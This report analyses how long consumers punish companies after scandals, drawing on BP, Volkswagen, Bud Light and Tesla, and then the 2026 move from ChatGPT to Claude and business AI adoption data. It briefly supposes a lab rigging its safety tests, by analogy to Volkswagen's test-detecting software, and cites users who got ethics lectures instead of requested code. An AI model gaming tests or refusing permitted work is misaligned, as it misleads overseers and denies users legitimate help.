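Comparing a company with its rivals can mismeasure the loss if the scandal affects the rivals too. When 100 customers move from one lab to another, the gap between the two labs changes by 200, so a direct comparison makes the loss look twice as large as it is. If the scandal makes people distrust the whole industry, rivals also lose customers, and the comparison understates the loss.

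### An oil spill and an emissions fraud

In April 2010 an explosion at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico led to the world's largest accidental oil spill at sea. *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship* (Barrage, Chyn and Hastings, 2020) compared BP filling stations with other brands' stations in areas without a BP station, which excluded most of the rivals that might have gained BP's customers. The sales figures cover only drivers with fleet cards, many of whom buy fuel for work.

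| Month in 2010 | Effect on BP's price per gallon | Effect on BP's fleet-card sales |
|---|---|---|
| May | -2.9 cents | -4.2% |
| June | -1.5 cents | -7.5% |
| August | -1.4 cents | -6.7% |
| October | -0.7 cents | -2.5% |
| December | -0.7 cents | -4.8% |

By December, the price effect had shrunk to about a quarter of its peak, and the sales effect to about two-thirds of its peak. The sales loss was still slightly larger in December than in May. The monthly estimates vary widely, with no clear effect on either prices or sales in September, so the exact fractions deserve little weight. The data end in December.

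BP stations also cut their prices to keep customers, so the drop in sales alone understates the punishment. Lower sales and lower prices together would have reduced a station's gross profit on fuel by about 21% in May and 9% in December, assuming the average retail margin of 16.3 cents a gallon that Barrage and colleagues cite. Much of that loss probably fell on independent dealers, who own or lease most American filling stations.

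From 2000 to 2008, BP advertised itself as "Beyond Petroleum", and in a 2008 survey a third of people considered it a green brand. After the spill, its prices fell less in places where it had advertised more. BP might have advertised more where people already liked it, so Barrage and colleagues used only the differences in advertising that came from the number of local elections during BP's campaign. Political advertisements crowd out other advertising, and election dates have nothing to do with BP. By this method, an extra $3.6 million of advertising in a local media market reduced the fall in price by 1.44 cents a gallon, which was nearly all of the average fall. The advertising did not clearly protect sales. In areas with little advertising, BP lost about 6% of its stations to other brands, and it had no detectable loss elsewhere.

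The advertisements may have persuaded people that the spill was bad luck, although a national commission traced it to mistakes by BP and its contractors. BP's brand seems to have limited its losses, which fits poorly with Klein and Leffler's argument that a company forfeits its brand when buyers catch it cheating. A lab that advertised its caution might likewise lose less after an accident, even if it had not been careful.

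Volkswagen's scandal involved dishonesty as well as harm. In September 2015 American regulators revealed that its diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and fully controlled pollution only during the test. The closest AI equivalent would be a lab that rigged its safety tests. The Volkswagen brand's American sales fell from about 349,000 cars in 2015 to 323,000 in 2016, and passed the 2015 figure again in 2018. But the company had also stopped selling diesels there, previously about a fifth of its sales, so these totals are weak evidence of how long buyers stayed angry.

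Researchers have better evidence about Volkswagen's competitors. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the scandal lowered the value American buyers put on other German makers' cars by an average of $2,057 and cut those makers' annual sales by 34.6%. An earlier version put the loss at about 105,000 vehicles, or roughly 15% of a year's American sales for BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The earlier version attributed the loss mainly to damage to German carmakers' reputation, and to a lesser extent to a move away from diesel.

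If AI customers reacted this way, a careful lab would lose business because of a careless rival. That would give the careful lab a reason to support rules that constrain its rival.

### When customers punish politics

In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, an American company that sells beans and other Latino foods, praised President Trump. Calls for a boycott far outnumbered messages of support, but *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Tuchman, Liaukonytė and Zhu, 2022) found that Goya's sales rose 22%. Supporters bought Goya products to reward the company, in what is called a "buycott", and sales in heavily Republican counties rose 56.4%. The overall increase disappeared within three weeks. Latino shoppers, Goya's core customers, did not significantly cut their purchases. In heavily Democratic counties a modest boycott effect lasted up to eight weeks, according to SciTechDaily,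 and the first-time buyers from Republican areas did not keep buying.

Bronnenberg and Dubé (2022) suggested that the publicity may also have worked as ordinary advertising. Liaukonytė and colleagues replied that greater brand awareness would probably have raised sales for longer.

A company's total sales can return to normal while some customers are still punishing it. *Consuming Values* (Conway and Boxell, 2026) used card payments covering about a fifth of American consumption to study 116 controversial stances by companies, and inferred people's views from their donations. In the month after a widely known stance, donors who agreed with it spent 19% more at the company and those who disagreed spent 12% less. Both effects were weaker but still present a year later. The effect on total revenue was positive in the first month and too small to detect after that. A lab that takes a political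 stance might therefore change who its customers are without gaining many overall.

Bud Light's losses lasted much longer than Goya's gains. In April 2023 the beer brand sent personalised cans to Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer, and conservatives called for a boycott. MPR News ran the headline *Bud Light sales dip after trans promotion, but such boycotts are often short-lived* (2023). *The impact of the 2023 Bud Light boycott on alcohol purchases* (2026), a blog post, describes a study by the economist Aljoscha Janssen that followed 585 households that regularly bought Bud Light. Compared with similar households that drank other light beers, they cut their Bud Light purchases by 34% to 37% over the rest of 2023. Other beers replaced only about half of the lost volume, so a boycotted company's rivals do not always gain all the sales it loses, even when they sell close substitutes.

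Later figures show little recovery. MASB's *The Bud Light "Brand Divorce" Part 4* reports that the American market share of Bud Light's maker was down 5.63 percentage points in May 2023 and still down 4.62 points in January 2024, so 82% of the loss remained after eight months. Bud Light's own share of beer sales in American stores fell from more than 10% in February 2023 to 6.5% in the summer of 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Everything PR News' *Has Bud Light Recovered?* (2026) cites an analyst's estimate that the brand will sell 19.6% less beer in 2026 than in 2024.

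Some of the drop in Bud Light's sales would have happened anyway. Mittal (2023) calls the incident a "triggering event" and argues that the brand had been declining for years because of a mediocre product and poor management. A long decline could explain much of the fall since 2024, but not why regular buyers suddenly cut their purchases by a third in 2023 while drinkers of similar beers did not.

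Tesla's customers reacted to the politics of its chief executive, Elon Musk. Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025), in *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, compared counties with more and fewer Democratic voters before and after Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. Their simplest comparison failed a check for similar earlier trends, because Tesla had already been gaining ground faster in Democratic counties before the purchase. They then projected the earlier trend forward and, separately, compared Tesla with other electric and hybrid cars in the same counties. They halved the estimate from the second method because buyers switched from Tesla to those cars almost one for one, so each lost sale would otherwise have been counted twice.

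The two methods imply that Tesla's American sales would have been 67% to 83% higher between October 2022 and April 2025 without Musk's politics, which means Tesla lost 40% to 45% of its potential sales. By early 2025 the loss had reached about 60%. Industry analysts told Axios they were sceptical (*Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds*, 2025). The higher estimate implies expected sales of about 1.07 million cars a year, while Tesla's best year in the United States was around 671,000. Gillingham replied that Tesla could have produced that many cars. The reversal in Democratic counties is clear in the data, but its size depends heavily on how fast Tesla would otherwise have grown there.

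Tesla's recent sales figures give conflicting evidence on whether buyers have forgiven it. *Tesla sales jumped last quarter* (Condon, 2026) reports that worldwide deliveries in the second quarter of 2026 were 25% higher than a year earlier, while American sales were down an estimated 20%. Tesla had introduced cheaper models, and the Iran war had raised fuel prices, which increased European demand for electric cars. In the United States, the government had ended a tax break worth up to $7,500 on an electric car. *Tesla Is Reclaiming the U.S. EV Market as Legacy Automakers Retreat* (Otts, 2026) reports that Tesla's share of American electric car sales rose from 43% to 52% in a year. But other carmakers were pulling out of that market, so Tesla's share could have risen even if no angry customers had returned.

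### Deleting Uber and Facebook

In January 2017, taxi drivers in New York stopped picking up passengers at Kennedy airport for an hour to protest President Trump's travel ban. Uber turned off surge pricing there, which many people took as an attempt to undermine the strike. Its chief executive also sat on a Trump advisory council. Uber later told investors that hundreds of thousands of people had stopped using it within days of the #DeleteUber campaign.

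Customers boycotting Uber could easily switch to Lyft, which offered nearly the same service, often with the same drivers, and promised $1 million to a civil liberties group fighting the ban. Lyft estimated in its prospectus that its share of American rides rose from 22% in December 2016 to 39% in December 2018. The boycott was only one possible cause of this lasting change. Uber had several more scandals in 2017, including allegations of sexual harassment, and Lyft expanded into many new cities. Uber's worldwide trips still doubled that year, from about 1.8 billion to 3.7 billion.

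#DeleteFacebook followed news in March 2018 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on what Facebook later said could be 87 million users. In a Pew Research Center survey that spring, 26% of American adult users said they had deleted the app from their phones in the past year, and 42% said they had taken a break of several weeks or more. Yet Facebook reported 185 million daily users in the United States and Canada in the first quarter of 2018 and 186 million in the last. Pew also found that 69% of American adults used Facebook in early 2019, about the same as a year before.

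These findings can all be true. People could delete the app and still use the website, or take a break and return, and some did so for reasons unrelated to the scandal. Daily user counts also don't show whether people who stayed spent less time on Facebook. Facebook's users were the victims, which should have made them more likely to leave than if the company had harmed strangers. But their friends were still on Facebook, and Instagram, an obvious alternative, belonged to the same company.

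### What seems to make punishment last

| Case | Substitute | Switching cost | Visibility of use | Political identity | Repeat purchase | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP | Other filling stations | Very low | Some | Weak | Frequent | Price effect mostly gone in eight months, sales effect partly remained |
| Volkswagen | Other carmakers | Low at the next purchase | High | Weak | Every few years | Unclear, but sales passed the 2015 level in 2018 |
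| Goya | Other food brands | Low, apart from loyalty | Low | Strong | Frequent | Gain gone in three weeks, small boycott effect for up to eight |
| Bud Light | Very similar beers | Very low | High in bars | Strong | Frequent | More than a year, with little recovery |
| Tesla | A growing choice of electric cars | Low at the next purchase | High | Strong | Every few years | Grew for two and a half years, later recovery unclear |
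| Spotify | Other music services | Playlists and habits | Low | Moderate | Automatic each month | No measurable loss |
| Uber | Lyft | Very low | Low | Strong | Frequent | Lyft's gain lasted two years, cause uncertain |
| Facebook | None with the same friends | High | High among friends | Mixed | Free, daily use | No visible fall in American users |

Punishment seems to last when a company offends its existing customers and they can easily replace its product. Bud Light and Goya are the most useful cases to compare, because both sell cheap, familiar products with easy substitutes and both offended people politically. Bud Light offended many of its regular drinkers, whereas Goya's core customers mostly kept buying. Bud Light also gained no wave of supporters, and Good Morning America reports that its maker's attempt to calm conservatives angered people on the left as well. Like Bud Light,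 Tesla offended the people most likely to buy from it. However, eight famous cases that differ in so many ways cannot prove what makes punishment last, and they probably make it look more severe than it usually is, since few people study a boycott that nobody noticed.

New provocations can also prolong the punishment. Musk gave Democrats fresh reasons to avoid Tesla for more than two years, so we can't tell from the growing loss how long people would have punished a single act. The spill's effects on BP were largest in the weeks when Americans searched most for news of it. A lab might be able to wait for public attention to fade after one bad incident, but a series of incidents might prevent that.

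The largest well-measured losses of a company's own customers were over politics. Bud Light lost about a third of its regular buyers' purchases, and Tesla lost perhaps 40% or more of its expected sales. BP lost at most 7.5% of its fleet-card sales after its oil spill. Spotify's critics objected to both harmful COVID-19 misinformation and Rogan's politics, but it lost no measurable number of subscribers. An AI accident that hurt strangers would resemble the BP spill more than the Bud Light boycott, unless people came to see the lab as belonging to the other political side. Customers might then punish the lab severely, but over its perceived politics, which would give it little incentive to improve its safety.

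Like Spotify's customers, chatbot customers pay by the month, build up a history they would not want to lose, and mostly use the product in private, where friends are unlikely to notice which one they chose. This should make fewer people leave after a scandal. But the difficulty of switching may also keep those who do leave away for longer, because within a few months their saved work and habits are with the new lab. Going back would mean moving everything again, whereas a Bud Light drinker can go back on the next trip to the shop.

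## The move from ChatGPT to Claude in early 2026

At the end of February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took different positions in a dispute with the Pentagon, and many Americans responded by deleting ChatGPT or downloading Claude. But a boycott of ChatGPT had begun weeks earlier, and Claude was already growing quickly, so the dispute can explain only part of what customers did that spring.

### The boycott before the dispute

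The QuitGPT campaign began in January 2026 with mostly political grievances. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump. ICE, the immigration agency, was using a tool that ran on an OpenAI model to screen job applicants' résumés. By mid-February, QuitGPT was also blaming ChatGPT for psychosis and emotional dependence among its users, and criticising OpenAI's plans for advertisements, its data centres and its spending against state AI laws.

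The organisers said they would stop pushing the boycott once OpenAI's executives committed to ending their donations to Trump, the Republicans and the tech industry's political fund. They set no condition about the safety of OpenAI's models.

Alfred Stephen, a software developer, cancelled his subscription over Brockman's donation. When a survey asked what OpenAI could do to keep him, he wrote "Don't support the fascist regime", according to Futurism. Others were unhappy with the product. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* describes users who asked for code and got a lecture on ethics.

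The 700,000 in that headline was the campaign's own figure, and it included anyone who had joined online or shared the campaign on social media, whether or not they had cancelled. In TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, the organisers said that more than 17,000 people had signed a pledge saying they had cancelled or would cancel. In early March the campaign claimed 2.5 million actions, including 1.5 million cancelled subscriptions, according to MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest*. By June it claimed four million, as quoted in Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*. That total combined signatures, social media shares and "credible app usage data", so someone who signed, posted and deleted the app could presumably be counted three times.

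At $20 a month, 17,000 cancellations would cost OpenAI $340,000 a month, and 1.5 million would cost it $30 million. Alberto's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* puts the company's individual subscribers at 35 million, so 1.5 million would be about 4% of them. No outside data confirm either cancellation figure.

### Two companies and the Pentagon

The dispute was about two limits on the Defense Department's use of Claude, which already ran on the department's classified networks. Anthropic did not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to let the department use Claude as it saw fit or risk losing its contract (Fortune, 2026).

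Anthropic refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to autonomous weapons because he considered today's models too unreliable, but he offered to help improve them and accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He also said Anthropic would strongly prefer to keep working with the department.

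The Pentagon would sign only contracts that allowed every lawful use. President Trump said Anthropic's "selfishness" was putting American lives at risk, according to an interview transcript from The Singju Post. On February 27 he ordered federal departments to stop using the company's products, with six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never applied to an American company. Anthropic lost a $200 million contract and later challenged the decision in court.

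Hours after the government acted, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply AI for classified work. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company said it did so mainly because it thought the American military needed strong AI models and because it wanted to calm relations between the department and the labs. It opposed the action against Anthropic and asked the government to offer every lab the same terms.

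OpenAI said it had kept both of Anthropic's limits and added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The companies differed over enforcement. Anthropic wanted the contract to spell out the limits, while OpenAI accepted "any lawful purpose", according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*. OpenAI relied on existing law, running the models only in the cloud under its own safety software, and having its own staff involved. It argued that this gave better protection than Anthropic's original contract. A senior official, Jeremy Lewin, said Anthropic had rejected the same compromise, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. Amodei said the terms Anthropic saw did not accept its exceptions "in any meaningful way".

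### The first weekend

Most of the early figures come from Sensor Tower, which estimates app use. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, gives the following changes from one day to the next in the United States.

| Measure | Friday, February 27 | Saturday, February 28 | Sunday, March 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls | – | +295% | – |
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | -13% | -5% |
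| ChatGPT daily users | – | -13% | -5% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | – |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |
| Claude subscription revenue in the app | +28% | +25% | – |

The best-known figure from the episode, 295%, means that almost four times as many people deleted the ChatGPT app on Saturday as on Friday. It does not measure the share of users who left. If, hypothetically, one in 1,000 users deleted the app on Friday, about four in 1,000 did on Saturday. From February 28 to March 3, uninstalls averaged three times their earlier level, but deleting the app does not cancel a subscription.

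Together, Claude's two increases roughly doubled its downloads between Thursday and Saturday. ChatGPT's downloads on Sunday were only about 6% below Thursday's, because they had risen on Friday. The drop in ChatGPT's daily users partly reflects the weekend, when people work less. Daily users were down 2% from the previous Monday, February 23.

Claude's daily revenue from subscriptions bought in the app rose by 60% in two days, which is better evidence of commitment than downloads because these customers paid. Anthropic had also recently released a tool for importing the information another chatbot has stored about its user, which makes switching easier.

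The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude reached first place in Apple's American App Store on Saturday and was the most popular app on all American phones by Monday. These rankings reflect current downloads, which puts a product that most people already have at a disadvantage. Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. On Monday, Claude's worldwide daily users rose by 10% and ChatGPT's by 3%. At a ratio of 60 to 1, ChatGPT added about 18 times as many daily users as Claude, although some of them were probably just returning to work after the weekend.

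Much of Claude's rise in the rankings also came before the dispute. It ranked 124th on January 28, and Lee's figures suggest it was in the twenties by February 22, two days before Hegseth's ultimatum. But the last twenty places probably took many more downloads than the first hundred.

### A decline that had already begun

ChatGPT's share of chatbot app use fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, or about two percentage points a month. The figures come from Apptopia, which published them on its website in *Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026). The newsletter Big Technology first reported them, according to *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026).

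Alberto describes the series as US data, which is doubtful. Blacker does not name a country, and the January edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) put ChatGPT's share of daily users at about 35% in the United States and close to 50% worldwide. The 45.3% may therefore be closer to a worldwide figure.

Gemini's share rose by 10.5 points over the year and Grok's by 13.6, which together account for all of ChatGPT's loss. Grok is the chatbot that QuitGPT most strongly warned people against, and xAI came last of the five big labs in every safety rating. So a preference for careful labs probably didn't drive most of this change. The market also grew by 152%. If that refers to daily users, ChatGPT ended the year with about 65% more of them, despite its smaller share.

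ChatGPT's share was already falling steeply before the dispute, so any effect of the dispute would be in addition to that decline. The boycott was also small relative to ChatGPT's user base. Even if each of QuitGPT's 2.5 million actions in March had been a different person leaving, they would have made up less than 0.3% of the roughly 900 million weekly users that Alberto reports.

### Whether the switch lasted

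Later figures seem to contradict each other. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reports Sensor Tower's worldwide shares for the end of May. The June edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) covers American phones, and Zou asked American users about their habits the same month. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports the newest estimate, for September, from the company Graphite.

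| Source | What it counts | Date in 2026 | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor Tower, in Tech Newsday | Share of monthly users, worldwide | End of May | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Apptopia | Share of mobile app market, United States | About May | – | – | about 17% |
| Zou | Used in the past month, United States | June | 86% | 77% | 34% |
| Zou | Main assistant, United States | June | 58% | 25% | 7% |
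| Graphite, in EconoTimes | Share of web and app sessions across six services | September | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% |

An invented example shows how all of these could be right. Ten people use ChatGPT, and three of them also use Claude, one of them as their main assistant. Counting people once for each product they use gives 13 users, of which ChatGPT has 77% and Claude 23%. By main assistant, the split is 90% to 10%. If each person opens their main assistant 30 times a month and a second assistant five times, ChatGPT has 87% of sessions. If another of the three made Claude their main assistant but still sometimes opened ChatGPT, the shares of users would not change.

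Sensor Tower's percentages seem to work like the first of these measures. They match each product's monthly users (1.1 billion for ChatGPT and 245 million for Claude) divided by the total for all assistants, so someone who uses three assistants counts three times. Graphite's measure gives most weight to people who open a chatbot many times a day. It leaves out Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI, and counts only visits to websites and apps, so it would miss software that uses Claude behind the scenes. The percentages also depend on which market is measured. Charles River Associates' *Three Bets on AIs Future* (2026) put ChatGPT at 78.5% of the mobile market in December 2025, a month before Apptopia's 45.3%.

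Claude's growth outlasted the news coverage. Apptopia estimates that its daily users on American phones rose by 1,100% during 2026, while ChatGPT's fell by 12%. Yet Apptopia concludes that Claude was not taking mobile users from ChatGPT. The share of ChatGPT's users who also used Claude rose from 1.4% in January to 3.7% in May. The share of Claude's users who also used ChatGPT was already 58.3% in January and rose as well, when it should have fallen if most of Claude's new users had abandoned ChatGPT.

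Zou's survey is consistent with multihoming. About a third of American AI users had used Claude in the past month, but only one in five of those used it as their main assistant. Claude was the main choice for 33% of coding tasks, and many people may use it for little else. A single survey cannot show how many people had changed their main assistant since February. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a small survey, found that 11 of the 14 people who had switched to Claude as their main assistant came from ChatGPT, which is unsurprising because most people start with ChatGPT.

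Subscriptions show the clearest movement. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* used emailed receipts to follow 2,439 Americans who were paying for both services at the end of December 2025. By June 30, 24.7% paid only for Claude and 5.0% only for ChatGPT. Based on YipitData's other figures, about two-thirds still paid for both and about 3% for neither.

Among customers who were paying for both services before the dispute, about five times as many dropped only ChatGPT as dropped only Claude. But they had already chosen to pay for Claude, so they were unusually likely to prefer it. They also made up less than 6% of the panel's ChatGPT subscribers, and those who kept only Claude made up about 1.4%. Among people who paid only for ChatGPT in December, 19.6% had stopped by June, but YipitData does not report how many of them moved to Claude.

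YipitData warns that it may miss some ChatGPT cancellations, that its panel leans male and upper-middle-income, and that its results do not show that Claude caused anyone to leave ChatGPT. The most useful addition would be the same calculation for the six months before December, because if dual subscribers were already dropping ChatGPT five times as often then, the dispute may have changed little.

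ChatGPT shows little lasting damage worldwide. Its app reached one billion monthly users in May, according to Sensor Tower (2026). Graphite found that ChatGPT's sessions were largely flat from July 2025 to June 2026, then rose to a record 61.35 billion in September. Growth had stopped at least six months before the boycott, so the boycott cannot have caused the initial stall. Calculating how durable the switch was would require an estimate of how many customers each company would have had without the dispute, which nobody seems to have made.

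### Other reasons to choose Claude

The dispute almost certainly caused the jump that weekend. Claude's downloads surged on the day the government acted, and ChatGPT's uninstalls surged a day later, after people heard about OpenAI's agreement. Slower causes could not easily produce such sudden changes, but they may explain more of Claude's growth over the year.

Better products are probably the most important alternative explanation for Claude's growth. Anthropic released two strong models in February, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and gave free users some previously paid features. Apptopia estimates that the time people spent in Claude's app had already risen by 283% from June to December 2025. To separate the effect of the products from that of the Pentagon dispute, a researcher could compare countries that heard little about the dispute with countries that heard a lot about it but got the same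 models. If Claude grew as fast in both, the dispute mattered little in the long run.

Anthropic also ran Super Bowl commercials on February 8 that mocked the idea of ads in chatbots. If the commercials won many customers, Claude's gains should have begun that evening and been largest in the parts of the country where viewership was highest.

Advertisements in ChatGPT may also have driven some people away, since Zou's respondents disliked sponsored answers. OpenAI was testing the advertisements on Americans with the free and cheapest paid plans. It could measure their effect by checking whether people who saw them cancelled or stopped using ChatGPT more often than similar people who did not. Subscribers on the more expensive plans saw no advertisements, so a rise in their cancellations would need another explanation.

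Dislike of the Trump administration is harder to separate from the dispute, because the administration was a party to it. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that Trump called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", and that people on social media cited Brockman's donation as a reason to leave ChatGPT. In the same month, the podcaster Scott Galloway was urging people to oppose Trump by dropping Amazon, Apple and Netflix (Stoller, 2026, *Your spend as a 'weapon'*), none of which had made a decision about autonomous weapons.

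The method that Gillingham and colleagues used for Tesla would help show whether politics drove the switch. If it did, ChatGPT should have lost far more users in Democratic counties than in Republican ones, after allowing for earlier trends. Similar losses in both would suggest a motive with broader appeal, such as concern about surveillance. Receipts with exact dates would also help show whether cancellations clustered in the days after Brockman's donation became public, after the first advertisements or after the Pentagon agreement.

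Publicity may also have mattered. A fight with the president put Claude, a less familiar product, in the news for a week, and some people may have tried it out of curiosity. Gemini is a rough comparison, because it was better known and QuitGPT recommended it (Euronews, 2026). Its American downloads rose by 9% as the dispute broke, compared with its usual 2% a day. That is much less than Claude's increase, though Gemini is so much bigger that 9% could still be a lot of people. The gap suggests that most new Claude users were drawn to Anthropic in particular rather than to any alternative to OpenAI.

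### Safety or a political stance

Anthropic's two limits relate to third-party safety because they could protect soldiers, civilians and people under surveillance who have never used Claude. A customer who switched to Claude for that reason was rewarding a kind of safety, if they were right that Anthropic's approach offered more protection.

Few customers could have judged which company's approach was better, since OpenAI said it would enforce the same limits more effectively. That required knowing how the contracts would work in practice, how well OpenAI's software could detect a forbidden use, and what current law allows. For most people this was a credence quality, one that buyers can't verify even after using the product, and they probably judged by which company had stood up to the government.

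Some of them may also have misunderstood what Anthropic did. Lee describes the company as refusing to partner with the Department of War, but Amodei had asked to continue the partnership with two exceptions. Someone who moved to Claude because they oppose all military AI chose a company that says it was the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks.

The boycott's demands are more clearly political. The boycott would have continued if OpenAI had doubled its spending on safety tests but its executives had kept donating. The campaign also complained about psychosis and emotional dependence, which are user safety issues. But it recommended Gemini, whose maker later received a slightly lower overall grade than OpenAI in the Future of Life Institute's index.

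People whose main worry is catastrophic risk may not want to reward any of these companies. In September, Marcus (2026) called for a boycott of the whole technology in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, because he thinks the frontier labs are doing something irreversible and dangerous without the public's consent. He quoted an Anthropic employee's warning about human extinction as a reason to act. Such a boycott would not move customers from careless labs to careful ones.

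In February, Anthropic also released a new safety framework with a weaker pledge to pause, a change that bore more directly on catastrophic risk than the Pentagon dispute did. Any customers who left over this were too few to stop Claude reaching the top of the App Store that month. The dispute may have drawn attention away from the new framework, and some people may think the framework is better than the old one. Even so, customers reacted much more visibly to the dispute than to the weaker pledge.

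## What business and government customers reward

The people who deleted ChatGPT over the Pentagon agreement were mostly choosing an app for themselves. A company buying AI spends much more, and whoever makes the choice usually has to defend it to lawyers, security staff and accountants. Business spending on deploying AI has reached $177 billion, more than four times the size of the market a year earlier, according to *2026* (2026), a yearly report by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that backs Anthropic.

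### What a company checks before it buys

In a typical purchase, the buyer's security staff send the supplier a questionnaire and ask for an independent audit. Lawyers negotiate how long the supplier may keep the buyer's data, whether it may train models on that data, and who pays if something goes wrong. Engineers test the model on the buyer's own work.

A business has two advantages over an individual subscriber. It can measure a model's reliability on thousands of past cases where it already knows the right answer. It can also write a promise it cannot check, such as the deletion of its data, into a contract with damages for breach.

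Companies pay for reliability because they bear the cost of mistakes. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. Companies also pay for confidentiality because a leak could expose trade secrets or customers' records, and for compliance because a bank or hospital that breaks data-protection law risks a fine.

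A company has little commercial reason to pay for most safety measures that protect other people. It gains almost nothing if the model it uses to process invoices also refuses to help a stranger make a weapon, or if the lab guards that model well against foreign spies. A bank might suffer from a cyberattack that someone planned with AI, but it faces that danger whichever lab it buys from. The main exception is that customers may avoid depending on a careless lab if they expect regulators to shut it down after an accident.

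Surveys of business buyers tend to combine safety for the buyer with safety for third parties. In 2024 Menlo surveyed 600 American IT decision-makers, and 46% gave security and safety as a reason for changing models, compared with 44% for price and 42% for performance. The three figures are too close for the order to mean much, and a buyer who feared a data leak would have given the same answer as one who feared a catastrophe. No public survey seems to have asked business buyers to rank safety for third parties against price and performance.

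### The Ramp AI Index

The best public record of what American companies buy comes from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays invoices for other businesses. Each month it publishes the share of its customers that paid each AI company.

| Month | Paid Anthropic | Paid OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% |
| December 2025 | 16.7% | 36.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| February 2026 | 24.4% | about 35% |
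| March 2026 | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| May 2026 | about 41% | about 40% |
| August 2026 | 43.8% | 39.8% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business adoption in April and was about four points ahead in October, the latest month available. Both companies gained about seven points between April and May, although Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reported that OpenAI had grown only 0.3% over the whole previous year. A change in Ramp's sample or method probably explains much of that jump, so the gap between the two companies is more reliable than either company's growth since January.

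Ramp's customers are not typical businesses. Ramp is popular with Silicon Valley companies, and its data miss many large companies that manage their spending through other providers. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares Ramp's finding that 55.9% of its customers paid for AI in September with a spring Census Bureau survey, in which 19.8% of American businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks. The two questions differ, but the sample clearly matters too. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) presents Ramp's figure as "more than half of all businesses", which the sample cannot support. Ramp's data also miss free tools and undercount Google, because many businesses get Gemini as part of their office software.

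The sample's bias favours Anthropic. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026) reports that in March, when OpenAI still led across the whole sample, Anthropic led by 66% to 59% among venture-backed companies. Anthropic also led in software, finance and professional services, while OpenAI led in every other sector. A representative sample might therefore have shown OpenAI in the lead for longer.

The index also counts a small start-up and a heavy user as one customer each. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), by Ramp's lead economist, reports that about 1% of businesses supply 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from companies on Ramp. In October Anthropic gained more customers than OpenAI, but businesses' spending on Anthropic's models grew by only 0.5%, compared with 2.1% for OpenAI's.

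### Whether safety explains Anthropic's growth

The Pentagon dispute only came to a head in the last days of February, so if companies had moved to Anthropic because of its position, its growth should have jumped in March. The share of companies paying Anthropic rose 2.8 percentage points in January, 4.9 in February and 6.3 in March. February and March were both records, but companies made nearly all of February's payments before the dispute came to a head. Compared with growth at February's pace, Anthropic gained an extra 1.4 points in March, or about one company in 70. The dispute's true effect could be smaller, because growth was already accelerating, or larger, because growth might otherwise have slowed.

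Few companies seem to have dropped OpenAI in protest. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* reports that in January, 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, and about 4% of each company's customers were leaving every month. Kharazian concluded that businesses were adding Claude, not switching to it. That is slightly too strong, because 4% of OpenAI's customers was about 1.4% of all the companies in the sample, and some of them could have moved to Anthropic. But many companies still paid both in October. Anthropic's and OpenAI's shares added up to 85.4%, while only 56.8% of companies paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% of companies, and at least 64% of Anthropic's customers, must have paid both.

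A company that pays several suppliers by usage can more easily punish one of them, by sending more of its work to the others without cancelling anything. The index would miss such a shift. Spending figures would show it, but Ramp publishes few of these by company, and they would not show why the work moved.

Coding tools better explain most of the growth. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, published in March, describes how Claude first became popular with engineers and other early adopters, who then helped it spread. By February, Anthropic was winning about 70% of first-time buyers who chose between it and OpenAI, a reversal from 2025.

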